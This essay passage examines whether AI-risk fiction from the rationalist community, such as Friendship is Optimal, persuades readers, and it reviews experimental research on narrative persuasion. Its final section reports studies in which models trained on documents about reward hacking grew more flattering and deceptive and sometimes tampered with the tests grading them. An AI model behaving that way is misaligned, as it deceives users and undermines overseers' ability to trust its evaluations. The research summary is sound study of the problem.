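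*Friendship is Optimal* is the story that community members have most deliberately tried to use as an introduction to AI risk. In an early LessWrong discussion of what to give people new to the subject, one reader recommended it because its AI is almost right. The person drawing up the list suspected that anyone who didn't like *My Little Pony* would miss most of what made Equestria attractive. The reader replied that its author, Iceman, had written for a general audience, and that the ponies help because newcomers can examine a paradise that is someone else's fantasy without wanting it for themselves.

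The same reader suggested more generally that an introduction for beginners could leave out explosive self-improvement, since a capable AI might be dangerous without it. To accept the usual story, a newcomer has to believe that somebody will build a very capable AI, that it will then improve itself explosively, and that it will do great harm. With one step fewer to doubt, more people should be persuaded, and a writer can bring in the explosion later. *Friendship is Optimal* suits this advice fairly well, because CelestAI achieves a lot by talking to people.

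Another author doubted that careful stories matter much. After posting a comic story on LessWrong about an AI that wants people to write as much fan fiction as possible, he told critics of its logic that he cared only whether it was fun. In a later note he conceded that *Terminator 2* is a thoroughly irrational film that taught people to expect robot soldiers they could beat. He still thought it had probably done more than anything else in our lifetimes to make the public worry about AI, because it is easy to understand, moving and very popular.

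A popular film could persuade more people than a novella even if it persuaded a much smaller share of its audience. *Terminator 2* took more than $500 million in cinemas, or about 100 million tickets at $5 each. If it made one viewer in a thousand take the danger from AI seriously, it persuaded about 100,000 people. A novella with 20,000 readers could not match that even if it convinced all of them.

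But nobody has measured the one-in-a-thousand figure. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons and found that people who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. This fits the author's claim, though people who already dislike these weapons may also choose different films. Even if the films caused this opposition, it would do little to stop an AI like CelestAI, which doesn't need armed robots.

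### What experiments have found

Experiments can get around some of these problems because the researcher decides who reads what. The standard finding is about *transportation*, psychologists' word for being so absorbed in a story that you lose track of your surroundings. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, gave people a story in which a psychiatric patient on leave from his hospital stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The most absorbed readers were more likely to agree afterwards with beliefs the story implied, for example that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. They also noticed fewer things in the text that seemed false. Labeling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

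Green and Brock's result supports Yudkowsky's worry that people treat invented events as evidence. But they mostly measured how absorbed readers were and couldn't assign absorption at random. A reader who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping for that reason, in which case the belief caused some of the absorption.

Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard (2016) combined dozens of experiments in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*. The correlation between being given a story and agreeing with it was 0.17 for beliefs, from 37 studies with 7,376 people, and 0.19 for attitudes. At a correlation of 0.17, a randomly chosen person who got the story will hold the belief more strongly than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the story had no effect.

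Stories may persuade less in print than in other media. Fuyuan Shen, Vivian Sheer and Ruobing Li (2015), in *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication*, found an average correlation of only 0.06 between narrative and persuasion across 25 studies of health messages, and no reliable effect for stories in print. Braddock and Dillard found no difference between print and other media, so the question is open. The question matters here because nearly all of the community's fiction is text.

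In *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention*, Simon Zebregs and colleagues (2015) found that statistics did more to change people's beliefs and attitudes, while stories did more to change their intentions. The studies were mostly about health, where an intention might be to book a test. If the result holds outside health, it would fit the claim by admirers of *Methods of Rationality* that the book makes people want to act on what they believe. It would be less encouraging for an author hoping that a story will persuade skeptics who have already rejected the argument.

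Most experiments test people right after reading, but a story's effect on their beliefs doesn't always fade. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, put false claims about the real world into a story and found that readers believed them more after two weeks than at first. Perhaps readers remembered the claims but forgot where they came from.

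Only a few experiments deal with AI or robots. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel had 75 people meet Telenoid, a pale, limbless robot with a humanlike face. Some had first read a science fiction story about it, others a factual leaflet, and the rest nothing. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie than the other two groups did. Fiction can also make people more comfortable with machines, then. The friendly voices of Face or Yunna might do the same, whatever their authors intended.

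Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran the largest test, which used news headlines rather than fiction. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. At least for a few headlines and over a short time, this counters the common objection that takeover stories draw attention away from present problems.

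None of these experiments used *Friendship is Optimal*, *Methods of Rationality* or any other story from the community, and nobody seems to have published one that did. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could randomly assign people to read *Friendship is Optimal*, an essay making the same points or an unrelated novella, then ask them about AI a month later. If the effect were as large as Braddock and Dillard's average, about 130 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between readers of the two novellas. If it were as small as the effect for health messages, each group would need about 1,100 people. The analysis would have to include people who abandoned the novella, because the membership surveys miss them.

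### Language models as readers

This fiction also reaches language models, since developers train them on much of the public internet, and some researchers worry that stories about treacherous AI could teach a model to be treacherous. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues trained models on invented documents claiming that the AI Claude tends to cheat its scoring system. The documents contained no examples of cheating, but the models became more inclined to flatter and deceive, and occasionally tried to tamper with the tests that graded them. Further training of the kind companies normally use removed the worst of this behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models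 choose harmful actions more often in test questions, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45 percent to 9 percent. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. These results make the worry reasonable, but the researchers used large numbers of documents written for the purpose, and the community's fiction is tiny by comparison. If it totals 5 million words, it is less than a millionth of a training set of 10 trillion words. Copies and online discussion would raise that share, and a vivid character like CelestAI might influence a model more than her share of the text suggests. Nobody seems to have tested the fiction's effect by training one model with the stories and one without them.
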